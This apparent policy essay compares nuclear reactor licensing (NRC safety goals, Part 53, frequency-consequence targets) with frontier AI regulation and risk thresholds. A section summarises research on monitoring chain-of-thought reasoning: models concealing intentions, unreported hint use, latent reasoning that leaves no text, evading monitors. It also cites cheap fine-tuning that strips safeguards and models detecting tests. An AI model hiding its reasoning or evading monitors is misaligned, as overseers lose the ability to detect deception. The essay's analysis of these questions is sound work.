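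A model that qualifies can skip independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its developer also need not publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Like the nuclear test, the comparison covers new kinds of harm as well as larger ones. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and it can meet the "no known difference" standard more easily if it hasn't looked carefully for differences.

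Another company that modifies the model may take on the duties of a model provider. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

The computing power used to change a system is a poor measure of how much the change affects safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Similarly, a nuclear operator could not justify disabling a safety system on the grounds that the work cost little.

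California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. It doesn't define "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to report. Reactor operators also judge their own changes first, but they apply the regulator's criteria.

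The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was more specific about derived models. It covered a smaller model trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power, so a threshold based on the smaller model's own training can fail to cover it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it on the model of California's law.

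### Safety evidence that depends on the architecture

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps or have another model check them for signs of cheating or deception. A record of useful warnings from such checks is evidence about safety only for models that have to reason in writing.

Most of today's language models are transformers, which process each word through a fixed number of layers. During that pass, a later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one. A chain of reasoning that needs more steps than there are layers therefore has to go through the words the model writes, which it can read on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They expect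 monitoring of the written reasoning to work best on difficult tasks, where the model needs to write out the steps. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training could change that tendency.

Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring a model's written reasoning as an imperfect and fragile opportunity. More training on results alone could make the reasoning unreadable. Training it to look harmless could teach a model to hide its intentions, and a new architecture could remove the need to reason in text. The researchers recommend that developers measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release.

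One such architecture already existed when they wrote. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues took the list of numbers a model produces at the end of one pass and fed it back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. The model could then take several reasoning steps that left no text for a monitor to read.

Research on ordinary chains of thought gives mixed but fairly encouraging results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. But the models did not need written reasoning to use most of these hints. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models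 Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) set harder tasks and found that models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared many models in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Most were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought generally helped. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied. These results give some reason to apply evidence about monitoring one model to others that share its architecture, but they provide no evidence about a design that reasons in internal states.

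Developers normally freeze a model's weights before final testing, so the model they test is the one people use. If a model kept learning after release, its weights would change, and earlier test results would no longer exactly describe the model in use. Copies that learned from different users would also become less alike, so a clean record for one would be weaker evidence about the others.

### An update and a new architecture compared

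Suppose a developer has run model A for a year and has two possible successors. Model B has the same architecture and permissions, plus a month of training to improve its spreadsheet work. Model C reasons in internal states and keeps learning from its users. The developer wants to reuse A's safety evidence for both.

| Evidence about model A | Model B, the routine update | Model C, the new architecture |
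|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Rerun a short set, and the full set if scores rise | Keep the tests but repeat them all, then retest as the model learns |
| Attacks that got past safeguards | Retry them and search briefly for others | Use them as a starting list for a new search |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Keep it if samples show that the text is still informative | Discard it and find another way to detect deception |
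| Detectors that read internal activity | Recalibrate them on the new weights | Rebuild them and prove that they work |
| Filters on what goes in and comes out | Keep them after a short check | Keep the software but test it against the new model's outputs |
| Incidents during a year of use | Count them, with a discount for changed behaviour | Use them mainly to learn what users attempt |
| Security of the developer's computers | Keep the evidence if nothing has changed | Keep it, and add protection against users who feed the model harmful lessons |

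Even for C, the developer can keep some of the old work. A test that gives a model a task and examines the answer does not depend on how the model reached it, so the developer can reuse the test, though not the old result. With a detector trained on A's internal activity, neither the method nor the result may be reusable. A regulator could use this distinction to avoid requiring a company to start over.

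### Capability jumps within one architecture

When a new model is much more capable than its predecessor but has the same design, how much the old record counts depends on why it was clean. If the old model was unable to cause a harm, its record is no evidence that the new one will not. If it was able to cause the harm but behaved well, the good behaviour might carry over, but the new model will have opportunities its predecessor never had, including the opportunity to detect that it is being tested. If safeguards stopped the old model, they may fail against the more capable one.

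In reactor licensing, the nearest equivalent to scaling up an AI system is raising a plant's power. The licence states a maximum, and an operator needs an amendment to exceed it even if the reactor's basic design stays the same. AI has no single quantity that works as well. Computing power is easy to count but is only loosely related to danger. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but they can miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

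Most successors closely resemble the systems they replace. A developer usually reuses most of its training data, methods and safeguards, and many releases fix small faults or reduce costs. Treating each release as a new technology would waste reviewers' time and might delay safety fixes. The results of Guan and colleagues also suggest that at least one important safety property can persist through extensive further training.

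This reply is persuasive for updates that barely change capabilities or powers, which is roughly the group the European exemption describes. It is much weaker for a model released because it can do things the last one could not. An earlier model's failures are also better evidence about a new model than its successes are. If model A had a flaw, a close relative probably has it too unless someone fixed it, but A's clean record cannot rule out a flaw that appears only with a new ability.

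## Safety criteria that do not depend on the technology

The regulator needs a standard for judging an applicant's evidence, whether the applicant borrowed it or produced it. A required thickness for a steel pressure vessel is useless for judging a reactor that runs near atmospheric pressure. A technology-neutral criterion instead specifies the outcome the regulator wants, such as a limit on the public's risk of death, and lets the designer decide how to achieve it.

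### One-tenth of one percent

The NRC adopted its broadest safety goals in a 1986 policy statement, after the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident pressed it to explain its safety philosophy. Under the policy, people near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

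The Commission quantified "significant" by comparing the risk from reactors with the dangers people already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. White (2024) reports in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that the NRC has traditionally assumed that an American's annual risk is about 5 in 10,000 for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 for death from cancer.

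Early death: 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 2 million

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ per year, or one in 500,000

The first quantitative health objective applies to the average person within a mile of a nuclear plant's boundary, and the second to the average person within ten miles. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, about 200 of them die of cancer every year anyway. A plant that just met the second objective would add one cancer death every five years. Nobody could find that death in the health statistics, so a regulator can check the objective only by calculation.

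The Commission chose the 0.1 percent ratio by judgement, as a level low enough that living near a plant should cause no special concern. It did not mean that such a death would be acceptable as a routine event, and it did not regard every plant above that level as a significant danger.

The comparison also depends on which other deaths one counts. Americans' accidental death rate rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. A regulator that updated the objective every year would have let reactors become riskier because more people were overdosing. White doubts that overdoses belong in the comparison, since the policy refers to accidents to which people are "generally exposed". Cancer death rates also vary by place, and Mississippi's is about 50 percent higher than Utah's. Fixed numbers avoid these variations, but they no longer match the 0.1 percent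 rule exactly.

### Why core damage is the wrong measure for some reactors

The health objectives are defined in terms of deaths, so they can apply to any reactor. Using them directly is laborious because the analyst has to trace each accident from the first fault, through fuel damage and the escape of radioactive material, to the dose people receive. NRC staff therefore derived simpler substitutes for water-cooled plants. One is core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that severely damage the fuel, which should be below one in 10,000 per year. Another is the frequency of large releases that happen before people can evacuate, which should be below one in 100,000 per year.

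The second figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a single kind of accident accounts for nearly all the risk of early death. Then

risk of early death = frequency of the release × chance that the release kills a given person nearby

The staff took the last term from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, in which the worst early release gave a person nearby about a 3 percent chance of dying. Dividing 5×10⁻⁷ by 0.03 gives about 1.7×10⁻⁵, which they rounded down to 10⁻⁵. This figure is cautious for Surry because the accident with the 3 percent figure contributed only about 8 percent of the plant's calculated risk of early death, and the total was about one-thirtieth of the health objective.

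But the 3 percent figure is for Surry, a water-cooled reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat, in an accident where the containment fails early and badly. White points out that a microreactor might produce 5 megawatts, about a five-hundredth as much, and would contain far less radioactive material. A limit derived from Surry could force a microreactor's designer to prevent accidents that would harm almost no one.

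Core damage frequency is even less useful for molten-salt reactors that dissolve their fuel in the salt. The measure is based on solid fuel, which starts to release radioactive material when it is damaged. The fuel in these reactors is normally liquid, so depending on how the definition is read, the core is either always damaged or can never be damaged. Neither reading measures the danger to the public. Some radioactive gases also leave the salt in normal operation, and the plant has to collect and store them. A leak from the storage system could expose people while the core was working perfectly, so an applicant could truthfully report a core damage frequency of zero for an unsafe plant.

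### A line on a chart

A better method for unfamiliar designs is to compare how often an accident might happen with the radiation dose it would give someone at the edge of the site. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry, set out this method in its guidance NEI 18-04 (NEI, 2019). The guidance uses a frequency-consequence target, which is a line on a chart showing the largest dose that an event of each frequency should cause.

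The guidance gives doses in rem, a unit that reflects the biological effect of radiation. An American typically receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and man-made sources, and White puts a quickly fatal dose at around 500 rem. The target applies to a person who stays at the site boundary for the 30 days after a release begins. The table below lists the target's main points, and its last column is the product of the first two.

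| Event frequency per plant-year | Target dose in rem | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 | 0.0004 |

Straight lines connect these points on a chart with logarithmic scales. For example, an event expected once in 1,000 years has a target of 5 rem, and one expected once in 100,000 years has a target of about 110 rem.

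Most of the points come from older rules. The 0.1 rem is the NRC's annual limit for members of the public. NEI took the 1 rem from the Environmental Protection Agency's emergency guidance because it wanted no event likely in a plant's lifetime to require an emergency response outside the site. The 25 rem matches the dose limit that the NRC already used for serious accidents. A dose of 750 rem would almost certainly kill. Its frequency of one in 2 million equals the health objective for early death, so no single event on the line should exceed that objective by itself.

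The values in the last column fall as the accidents get worse. If the target kept risk equal at every frequency, it would allow a dose 100 times larger for an event 100 times rarer. Instead, the dose it allows for a one-in-10,000 event is only 25 times the dose for a one-in-100 event. The target is therefore stricter for a rare disaster than for a series of small releases with the same total dose.

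A plant could have fifty different accidents that each fall just below the line, so NEI 18-04 also sets limits for the whole plant. The combined frequency of events that give someone at the boundary more than 0.1 rem must not exceed one a year, and the total risk must meet both health objectives.

The NRC endorsed a revised version of the guidance in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020), and emphasised that the line is not a legal limit. It may license a design with an event above the line, or refuse one whose events all fall below it. Designers use the line to find the events and equipment that deserve the most attention. An event counts as risk-significant if it comes within a hundredth of the target and could give someone at the boundary more than 2.5 millirem, about three days' background radiation. Designers test this using the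 pessimistic end of their estimates for both frequency and dose. This is a sensible precaution for a plant that nobody has run, but it covers only the uncertainties the designers know about.

### The criteria in Part 53

Part 53 has separate criteria for two groups of accidents. Section 53.210 covers design-basis accidents, which designers use to set requirements for the plant's most important safety equipment. When designers analyse these accidents, they assume that only this equipment is available to limit the harm. The section keeps the 25 rem limit from Part 50, where the dose is what a person would receive at the site's exclusion boundary during any two hours after the release begins, or at the outer edge of a wider zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The limit is the same whatever the coolant or fuel.

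Section 53.220 covers licensing basis events other than design-basis accidents, including very rare ones. The plant's equipment, staff and programmes must be able to handle these events and must provide defence in depth. The applicant must also analyse the risk using "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that are "acceptable" to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the section gives no numerical values (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*).

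White explains why Part 53 needs a measure of total risk when Parts 50 and 52 do not. The older parts contain many detailed requirements for water-cooled plants, which together limit the total risk. When analysts later calculated the risk of plants that had been licensed without a risk calculation, most of the results were similar and met the NRC's objectives. Part 53 removes many of the detailed requirements. Its dose limits cover the accidents that designers expect or plan for, but a plant could meet them and still pose too large a risk from accidents expected less than once in 10,000 years.

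NRC staff originally wanted Part 53 to require plants to meet the health objectives themselves. Drafts from 2020 to 2023 would have made the objectives a legal requirement for the first time. All four commissioners rejected this. Annie Caputo wanted to keep the objectives as a gauge of safety but leave them out of the rule, while the chair, Christopher Hanson, thought that making them the only permitted measure could be "unnecessarily inflexible". In March 2024 the Commission told the staff to require a broader measure of the plant's total risk and to treat it as one requirement among several.

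### Whether "safe enough" needs a number

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the result for having "No Clear Definition of 'Safe Enough'". The institute, which supports nuclear power, generally likes the new rule but expects most applicants to use the established benchmarks because these carry the least regulatory risk. The health objectives would then become an unwritten standard, less predictable than a written one.

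White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, also supports new reactors but wanted applicants to have more freedom. In *NIA Comments on NRC's Rulemaking on the Part 53* (2025), it asked the NRC to keep a measure of overall safety but let applicants choose which one. They could use the health objectives, core damage frequency, the frequency of large early releases or a new measure. The assessment could be qualitative. The Alliance wanted the health objectives removed from the rule's text so that they would not become compulsory in practice. The NRC could use its guidance to record each measure it accepted, which would make later reviews more predictable.

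The NRC has since moved part of the way towards a written standard. In 2026 it issued a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes approaches its staff would accept. Applicants do not have to follow NRC guides, so an applicant with an unusual design can still argue for another measure. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a number in guidance gives most applicants a target and the NRC can correct it without rewriting the regulation. But staff can also relax the number more easily than they could a regulation.

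Other critics worry more about weaker protection than about unclear rules. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued for years that safety claims nobody has tested in operation should not excuse new reactors from protections such as containment buildings and evacuation plans. The accuracy of a risk estimate depends on how completely analysts have listed the possible accidents, and that list is most likely to be incomplete for a new design.

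The requirement for defence in depth partly answers this objection. Under eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a plant must never rely on a single layer of defence, "no matter how robust". The Breakthrough Institute criticizes this requirement, arguing that a reactor with strong natural safety features may have to add layers that hardly change its risk. That may be true if the features work as calculated, but the extra layer is there in case they do not, and the regulator cannot yet tell whether they will.

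The final rule is clearly less demanding than the proposal on one point. The proposed rule included the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are below the legal limit. *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the final rule omits the term, and that the NRC considered a reference to Part 20, its general radiation rules, sufficient. Operators must still have a programme to control radioactive discharges and monitor the environment. But a presidential order has told the NRC to reconsider the same principle in its general radiation rules, so the protection that the reference provides will depend on the next version of those rules.

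### Thresholds for AI

AI policy has had a similar argument about what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do unless stronger safeguards are in place, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might require that a model not increase the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

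Koessler and her co-authors thought risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to set risk thresholds anyway, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

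The EU's Code of Practice largely follows the capability approach. For each serious risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning. The Code sets no common numerical limit, so two companies could accept different levels of risk. Part 53 gives reactor applicants similar freedom, but the NRC must find their objectives acceptable before their plants can run.

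American state laws have set numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. It would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, without specifying what probability was unreasonable.

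On a frequency-consequence chart, 50 deaths would specify the consequence but not the frequency. Someone would still have to decide what probability of 50 deaths is tolerable, since a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance are both risks of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 likewise defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum probability for it.

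Some researchers also want developers to use probabilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, proposes that developers first set an explicit risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity, and then translate it into measurable warning signs and required safeguards. In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system, following the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Neither proposal sets the highest tolerable probability, which is a political question.

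### What a risk limit for AI would have to count

A reactor regulator can compare a burst pipe with a leaking gas tank by the radiation dose each would cause. There is no comparable unit for harms from AI. A model might help someone make a pathogen, drain bank accounts, deceive voters or sabotage the company that runs it. A regulator could convert all of these to money or to years of healthy life, but most of the disagreement would be about how to convert them.

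The NRC's health objectives for reactors leave out contaminated land and the suffering of people forced to leave their homes, which made up much of the harm at Fukushima. The NRC addresses these harms elsewhere or accepts that its main measure does not cover everything. An AI authority could likewise set separate limits for deaths and financial losses, and use judgement for harms that nobody knows how to measure, such as political manipulation.

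Misuse is harder to cover with such criteria, because attackers learn from one another and can quickly make a rare failure common. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals and regulates security separately. An AI authority could not do the same without ignoring several of the harms that prompted the laws. It could instead limit how much a model improves a person's chances of succeeding in a serious attempt, which is more stable than the frequency of misuse. Testers can estimate this improvement by giving only some participants access to the model and comparing the results, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are.

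The most serious mismatch is that a reactor mainly endangers the people living near it, while the users and victims of an AI system can be anywhere. A plant that is safe enough for its nearest neighbours is usually safer still for everyone else. A limit on individual risk works for reactors partly because few people live within a mile of one. If a regulator applied the NRC's limit on early deaths, one in 2 million per person per year, to a model that could affect all 8 billion people, it would permit an average of 4,000 deaths a year. It would also permit a one-in-2-million chance each year of killing everyone, because each person's risk would still be one in 2 million.

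An AI limit would therefore have to depend on how many people one event could kill. It could follow the shape of the nuclear target, though not its units. For illustration only, a regulator might tolerate an incident with 50 deaths no more than once in 1,000 years, and one with 5,000 deaths no more than once in a million years. The second incident kills 100 times as many people but must be 1,000 times rarer, so the expected number of deaths falls from 0.05 to 0.005 a year. Financial losses could have a separate limit.

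The regulator would also have to decide whether to apply the line to each model, each company or the whole industry. If 20 companies each independently posed a one-in-a-million annual risk, their combined annual risk would be about one in 50,000. Reactor criteria apply to each plant, and NEI 18-04 counts several reactors at one site together so that a designer cannot meet the target by splitting a large plant into small ones. AI developers could split a service among many models even more easily.

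Capability thresholds would still be useful, as core damage frequency is for water-cooled reactors. They are easier to measure than deaths, and an authority could derive them in the same way. Suppose the authority tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack through a given model, and releasing the model with no working safeguards would create a one-in-100 chance. The authority could then accept at most a one-in-100 probability of safeguard failure, which is the first figure divided by the second. A capability test would identify the models to which this calculation applies.

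Such a threshold can also fail the way core damage frequency fails for liquid fuel. A threshold designed for one person asking one model for dangerous instructions may miss a group of agents that each pass the test but do harm together. The authority would need to keep the original limit on harm and derive a new threshold from it when the old assumptions no longer held.

Probably nobody can yet estimate a one-in-a-million risk from AI with any confidence. An authority that treated the figure as a strict pass mark would either license nothing or encourage applicants to produce the required number. But if the limit is one in a million and a developer's own most favourable estimate is one in 1,000, the authority can still refuse a licence without knowing the true risk. When an estimate is close to the limit, the decision would depend mainly on the quality of the analysis behind it.

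## Evidence from analysis: choosing the accidents a design must survive

The analysis behind a risk estimate starts with a list of accidents, and the designer must show that the plant would cope with each one. The events on the final list, called licensing basis events, determine which equipment gets the strictest quality controls, so omitting an accident can leave a plant without a defence it needs.

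### From imagined disasters to a standard list

The physicist Edward Teller chaired the first US reactor safety committee from 1947 to 1949. Its members asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. They then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse, and if they succeeded, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) includes Teller's account, along with a 1959 remark by Clifford Beck of the regulatory staff. Beck thought it impossible to define a "credible" accident objectively, or to be sure that anyone had examined them all, but he believed that the search made plants safer.

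The regulator published a list of example accidents in 1966 and a full review plan for water-cooled plants in 1975. It never wrote an equivalent plan for other reactors, because demand seemed low and the designs varied too much. Its staff reviewed the early gas-cooled plants at Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain case by case.

NEI 18-04, the industry guidance that contains the frequency-consequence target, gives designers a method for making their own list. The electricity company Southern led the project behind it, and the Department of Energy shared the cost. *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Moe and Afzali, 2020) describes how the method selects events.

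### How designers build the list

An initiating event is a disturbance that forces a plant's control or safety systems to respond, such as a burst pipe, an operator's mistake or an earthquake. Designers start looking for these events before they have a risk model. They can ask how each component might fail, or what happens if the flow or temperature in each process is too high or too low. The search has to cover every part of the plant that holds radioactive material, including spent-fuel stores and waste systems, and every operating state, including refuelling.

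For each initiating event, the designers draw an event tree, which splits wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is an event sequence. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each sequence will happen and what dose it would cause at the site boundary. The designers group sequences that start and develop in similar ways, add up their frequencies, and put each group into one of three categories.

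| Category | Frequency per plant-year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | Likely to happen during a plant's life |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Unlikely at one plant, but possible somewhere in a fleet |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | Rare even across a fleet |

A plant-year is one plant running for one year, however many reactors it contains. Designers sort events by their mean frequency, but if the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the frequency estimate crosses a boundary between categories, they evaluate the event in both. The NRC warns them not to treat one in 2 million as a strict cutoff. They keep rarer sequences in the assessment and check for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes the plant behave much worse.

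The designers next choose the equipment that the plant will depend on most. They identify the functions, such as removing heat, that keep each design-basis event below the target. For each function, they select from the equipment that still works during that event and classify their selection as "safety-related". A middle class of equipment gets special treatment, such as reliability targets, because it noticeably reduces risk or provides a needed extra layer of protection. The remaining equipment gets no special treatment.

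The designers then turn each design-basis event into a harsher design-basis accident, in which only the safety-related equipment works, and recalculate the dose with pessimistic assumptions. The 95th percentile of that dose must stay within the 25 rem limit.

Finally, a panel of experts from several disciplines judges defence in depth. For each event, it checks whether at least two independent features protect the public and whether the design relies too heavily on any one of them. It can ask for a design change, stricter operating procedures or a better analysis. The designers repeat the process as the design matures, until the list of events stops changing.

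The method leaves out an older rule, the single-failure criterion. Under that rule, designers of water-cooled plants assume that one component of a safety system fails during each accident, however reliable that component is. The NRC accepts that NEI 18-04 makes the rule unnecessary, because the event trees already include single and multiple failures, and the panel checks the layers. This seems right if the failure probabilities are accurate, but the older rule has the advantage of working without them.

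### A power failure, step by step

Suppose a new reactor loses its outside power 0.1 times a year. An active cooling system, with pumps and backup generators, is then needed, and it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, a passive system that relies on natural air flow takes over, and this fails 1 time in 1,000. The event tree has three paths. The doses in this table are invented, and the targets come from the frequency-consequence line.

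| After the power fails | Frequency per year | Category | Dose (rem) | Target (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cooling works | 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.1 | Anticipated occurrence | 0 | 1 |
| Active cooling fails, passive cooling works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 | Design-basis event | 0.1 | 5 |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 | Beyond-design-basis event | 30 | about 480 |

All three doses are below their targets. The passive system has to be safety-related, because it is the only cooling left in the design-basis event. It also keeps the 30 rem accident rare. If it failed 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, that accident would happen once in 10,000 years, and its dose would exceed the 25 rem target for that frequency. The active system would probably go into the middle class, since without it the worst accident would be 100 times more frequent.

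Now suppose the dose in the design-basis event is 0.1 rem because an ordinary filter catches 95 percent of the radioactive material. The filter isn't safety-related, so the designers have to leave it out of the design-basis accident, and the dose rises to 2 rem. They then add other pessimistic assumptions and compare the result with 25 rem.

The multiplication in the table is valid only if the two cooling systems fail independently. Suppose that one power failure in 1,000 comes from an earthquake strong enough to wreck both systems. The worst accident then has a frequency of at least 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000 per year, which is 100 times the figure in the table, even though neither system's own reliability has changed. The designers would find this problem only if they looked for causes the failures might share.

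### Failure rates without operating data

The three failure figures in this example would come from different kinds of evidence. Loss of outside power depends largely on the local grid, for which utilities have decades of records. The active system may use ordinary pumps and generators with long records in other plants. Analysts call such records generic data. They are useful only if conditions are similar, since a pump that lasts for years in water may wear out quickly in molten salt.

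The passive system has few parts that could break. It is more likely to fail because a duct is blocked or the air removes less heat than the designers calculated. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore largely a judgement about how wrong the computer model could be, and the designers need tests to check it. Moe and Afzali expect a risk assessment made early in the design to rely much more on engineering judgement than a finished one does.

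Bayesian updating combines such a judgement with later data. Suppose the experts' estimate of 1 in 1,000 carries as much weight as half a failure in 500 trials. If the system then passes 100 realistic tests, the estimate becomes half a failure in 600 trials, or 1 in 1,200. One failure in those 100 tests would instead raise it to 1.5 in 600, or 1 in 400. A hundred successes hardly change the estimate, so the applicant would still rely mainly on the experts.

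Analysts also give a range for each rate. Suppose the passive system's failure probability has a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile ten times higher. For the lognormal distribution, a common choice for such estimates, the mean is then about 2.7 in 1,000. If the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, the mean is about 8.5 in 1,000. Since designers sort events by the mean, a wider range makes an accident look more frequent, and better data can improve the result even if the median stays the same. This gives designers a good incentive to collect data, but it also rewards overconfident experts, who give ranges that are too narrow.

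Engineering societies have written a standard for risk assessments of reactors not cooled by water. *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) reports that about 80 percent of its technical requirements match those for water-cooled plants. The rest cover topics such as sites with several reactors and assessments made early in the design. The standard helps a reviewer judge how carefully the analysts worked, but it cannot supply missing failure rates.

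### Accidents missing from the list

An accident that nobody has thought of has no frequency in the assessment, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk. If the listed accidents together cause one severe release in a million years, and an unlisted accident would cause one every 10,000 years, the true risk is about 100 times the calculated risk. The uncertainty ranges don't include this error, since they cover only the listed accidents.

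The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has pressed this point about new designs since at least 2019. It noted "a tendency to believe in the perfection of new designs", especially when designers have removed the accidents that dominated the risk in older plants. It warned that new designs will have new accidents and that "nature provides surprises". In 2020 the committee asked the NRC to make applicants with novel designs compensate for gaps in knowledge by searching systematically for hazards, without preconceptions. In 2021 it added that the first search should not use existing lists. It also wanted a licensing route with extra testing and monitoring, similar to prototype testing.

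The NRC's March 2026 guide adopted the idea of starting with "a blank sheet of paper". NRC staff reasoned that people who start from an old list tend to ask which entries apply and forget to ask what is missing. They may also carry over assumptions about how a plant behaves. The guide recommends a team of at least three people whose combined expertise runs from reactor physics to plant operation. Oddly, the NRC's formal quality-assurance rules apply to the final selection of events but not to the search for initiating events or the drawing of event trees, where an omission would be hardest to notice later. The NRC still expects quality controls on those steps.

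Reactor designers can find more possible accidents by searching carefully, but they cannot show that they have found them all. They have three further defences, each against a different kind of omission.

The first approach is to analyse a bounding accident, one at least as bad as any that could happen. The designer assumes a large release without explaining how it started and shows that the dose would still be tolerable. For a very small reactor this can be almost conclusive, because the plant cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. For a large reactor, a release of everything would be intolerable, so the designer has to argue that some barriers will hold, and choosing the bounding accident then requires knowing what could break them. An early draft of the NRC guide had a companion method based on bounding accidents, in which the applicant used the list of events to find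 a bounding one and estimated its consequences. Part 53 now lets applicants use other systematic risk evaluations in place of a probabilistic one.

Safety margins are the second defence. If fuel fails at 1,800 degrees and the worst listed accident heats it to 1,500, the plant can survive an unlisted accident that is somewhat hotter. But a temperature margin doesn't protect against a different kind of accident, such as a chemical attack on the fuel's coating.

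The third, defence in depth, requires the designer to know only that the layers will not all fail together, not what will go wrong. The NRC says it partly compensates for "residual unknowns". But the unlisted accidents that matter most are the ones that defeat several layers at once. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, which were separate pieces of equipment but stood on the same low ground.

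Together, these replies make a good case for licensing a design whose list of accidents might be incomplete. The case is strongest when physics limits the worst outcome and weakest when the applicant uses the risk assessment to justify removing a layer of protection.

### Sorting events by how they start

The NRC may soon change the way many applicants choose the accidents their designs must survive. The overhaul it proposed in July 2026, described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), would add general definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to Part 50. Part 50 already uses the term "design-basis events" to decide which equipment is safety-related, but its general definitions do not include the term. A draft guide issued with the proposal would sort events by the frequency of the initiating event, along with some qualitative criteria. The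 NRC chose not to sort by the frequency of whole event sequences because calculating it usually takes a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require.

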